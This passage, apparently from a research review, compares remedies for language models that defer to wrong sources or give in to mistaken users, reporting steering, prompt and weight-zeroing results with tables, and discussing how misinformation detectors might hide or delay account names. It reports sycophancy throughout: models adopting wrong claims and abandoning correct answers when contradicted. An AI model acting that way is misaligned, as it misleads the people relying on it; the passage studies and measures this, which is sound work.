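| GPT-OSS | 59.9% | 44.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% | 64.0% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% | 53.3% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% | 55.8% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

The result for Qwen3.5 is impressive, especially because the researchers calculated the direction from trivia alone and reused it on PIQA. The next three models improved but still followed the wrong source in 44 to 78% of cases, and Gemma-4 barely changed. Removing the related source direction, which comes only from wrong endorsements, also had some effect outside the original format, cutting agreement with a wrong source by about 20 to 31 points when the endorsement appeared in a system message or a block formatted as a retrieved document.

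To check for side effects, the researchers gave each model 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Average accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +0.5 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But the samples were so small that real losses of 6 to 14 points remain possible, depending on the model. These tests also contain no outside sources, so they could not show whether a model had stopped learning from good sources.

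Kumar and Chopra say they did not test whether the models still benefit from correct sources. Qwen3.5 answered 74.9% of the trivia questions correctly without a note, and removing the direction cut its wrong-source rate by 37.5 points. If that cut applies to the questions the model would otherwise get right, and the source is right 90% of the time, the formula for accuracy implies that the remedy saves about 28 answers per 1,000 questions. In the same 1,000 questions, correct sources could fix 226 wrong answers. The model ends up less accurate if the remedy reduces its uptake of those corrections by more than about 12 points.

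If a source is right only half the time, removing the direction would improve accuracy even if Qwen3.5 lost every correction. The remedy may therefore suit a system that reads unvetted web pages better than one that consults a good reference work. Qwen3.5 could well lose many corrections, because the researchers calculated the direction from right endorsements as well as wrong ones.

Mammen and colleagues also report that they could steer a model away from trusting high-ranking experts. The same question applies to their method, because in their tests a physician's right answer helped one model slightly more than a wrong one hurt it. Both methods require access to a model's activations, so customers who use a closed model through its maker's service cannot apply them.

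### What remedies for sycophancy do to useful corrections

Developers already have methods to stop models agreeing with mistaken users, and these might also reduce deference to mistaken sources. Kumar and Chopra tested a standard steering method for sycophancy, tuning its layer and strength separately for each model. It lowered agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points in Qwen3.5, 3.3 in GPT-OSS and 17.0 in OLMo-3.1. Agreement with wrong users hardly changed, falling by at most 2.8 points.

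Shapira and colleagues asked whether such methods also make models reject good information. They wrote two prompts that warn a model about its user and mention no other source. In the reflective prompt, they asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim is correct. In the assertive prompt, they told it to put truth above approval and not to change an answer merely because the user objects. They also tried steering two small open models with the average shift in activations that a user's wrong suggestion causes.

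They then measured how often each model adopted an answer when it came from a user and when the same answer came from a source described as trustworthy. Remedies that lowered the first rate usually lowered the second too. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models, which received only the prompts, and 0.90 for the open ones. Each drop was measured within a single model, so differences in confidence between models do not explain the pattern.

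These correlations do not show that the remedies made the models worse, because the adoption rate averages right and wrong suggestions. If the rate fell from 80% to 60%, a model's adoption of right suggestions could have fallen from 95% to 90% and of wrong ones from 65% to 30%, which would be excellent. But adoption of right suggestions could also have fallen from 95% to 60% and of wrong ones only from 65% to 60%, which would do more harm than good.

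When the researchers set 1,000 weights to zero, they measured the effects of right and wrong sources separately, and the models became less responsive to both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was much smaller when a source only said that the model's answer was wrong than when it named an answer. Zeroing the weights cut the effect of such objections by 15% when they were justified and 13% when they were not. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cuts were 34% and 41%, so the smaller loss for objections does not hold for both models.

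Some of these remedies also had drawbacks unrelated to sources. The table shows how often each model gave in to users, followed by its accuracy on two knowledge tests that included no user opinions. MMLU covers academic subjects, and TriviaQA consists of open factual questions.

| Model | Measure | Original | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
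| Llama-3.1-8B | Gave in to users | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| | MMLU | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| | TriviaQA | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 21.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gave in to users | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 50.3% | 29.4% |
| | MMLU | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| | TriviaQA | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 36.2% | 40.2% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the reflective prompt for Llama and might never notice that it lowered the model's MMLU score by 21 points. Larger models may well follow such a prompt with a smaller drop.

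Shapira and colleagues expect that models will need targeted training to separate bad deference from useful updating. They add that someone first has to decide how much weight a model should give to weaker signals, such as a user's claim to be an expert, and that the right weight depends on the model's role and the stakes.

### Hiding the account or revealing it later

Developers can also prevent a misinformation detector from relying on an account's name, badge or follower count by withholding them. In Huang and colleagues' study, hiding channel names improved results on organisations' false videos by about 10 points and worsened them on true ones by about as much. If both kinds of error matter equally, hiding names therefore does more harm than good for organisations that mostly post true videos. It also removes the main evidence about claims that content cannot settle, such as the date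 of a storm in genuine footage. And it may not fully work, because an institution's writing style can reveal the same information.

A developer could also have the model judge the content before revealing the source. The source could not influence the first judgement, and the developer could see how much the name changed it. This order appears to be untested for account names, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested models that always answered before learning what a news site had said, and the models still abandoned about 28% of their right answers when a site contradicted them.

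Results for users are mixed. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 57.6% of the time when the user's opinion came with the question and 84.7% of the time when the user objected after the model had answered. Qwen2.5-7B gave in less often when the objection came after its answer (38.1%) than when the opinion came with the question (50.6%). The later objections were also more forceful, so these figures do not isolate the effect of answering first.

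A stricter version would set the weight of the source outside the model. The model would estimate from the content alone how likely a claim is to be true, and ordinary software would then multiply the odds by a measured likelihood ratio for that type of account. No organisation's name, however impressive, could raise the odds by more than that ratio, and a developer could lower the ratio if a platform began to sell its badges. The approach needs a model whose probabilities are accurate and a ratio measured among claims that look equally plausible.

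An experiment could compare these options by giving a model the same true and false videos under four conditions: without the channel name, with the name, with the name revealed after a first rating, and with software applying the ratio. The researchers would need many more than six false videos from organisations, and they should score true and false videos separately. Revealing the name later would be worthwhile if it kept most of the 10-point gain on organisations' true videos and avoided most of the loss on their false ones.
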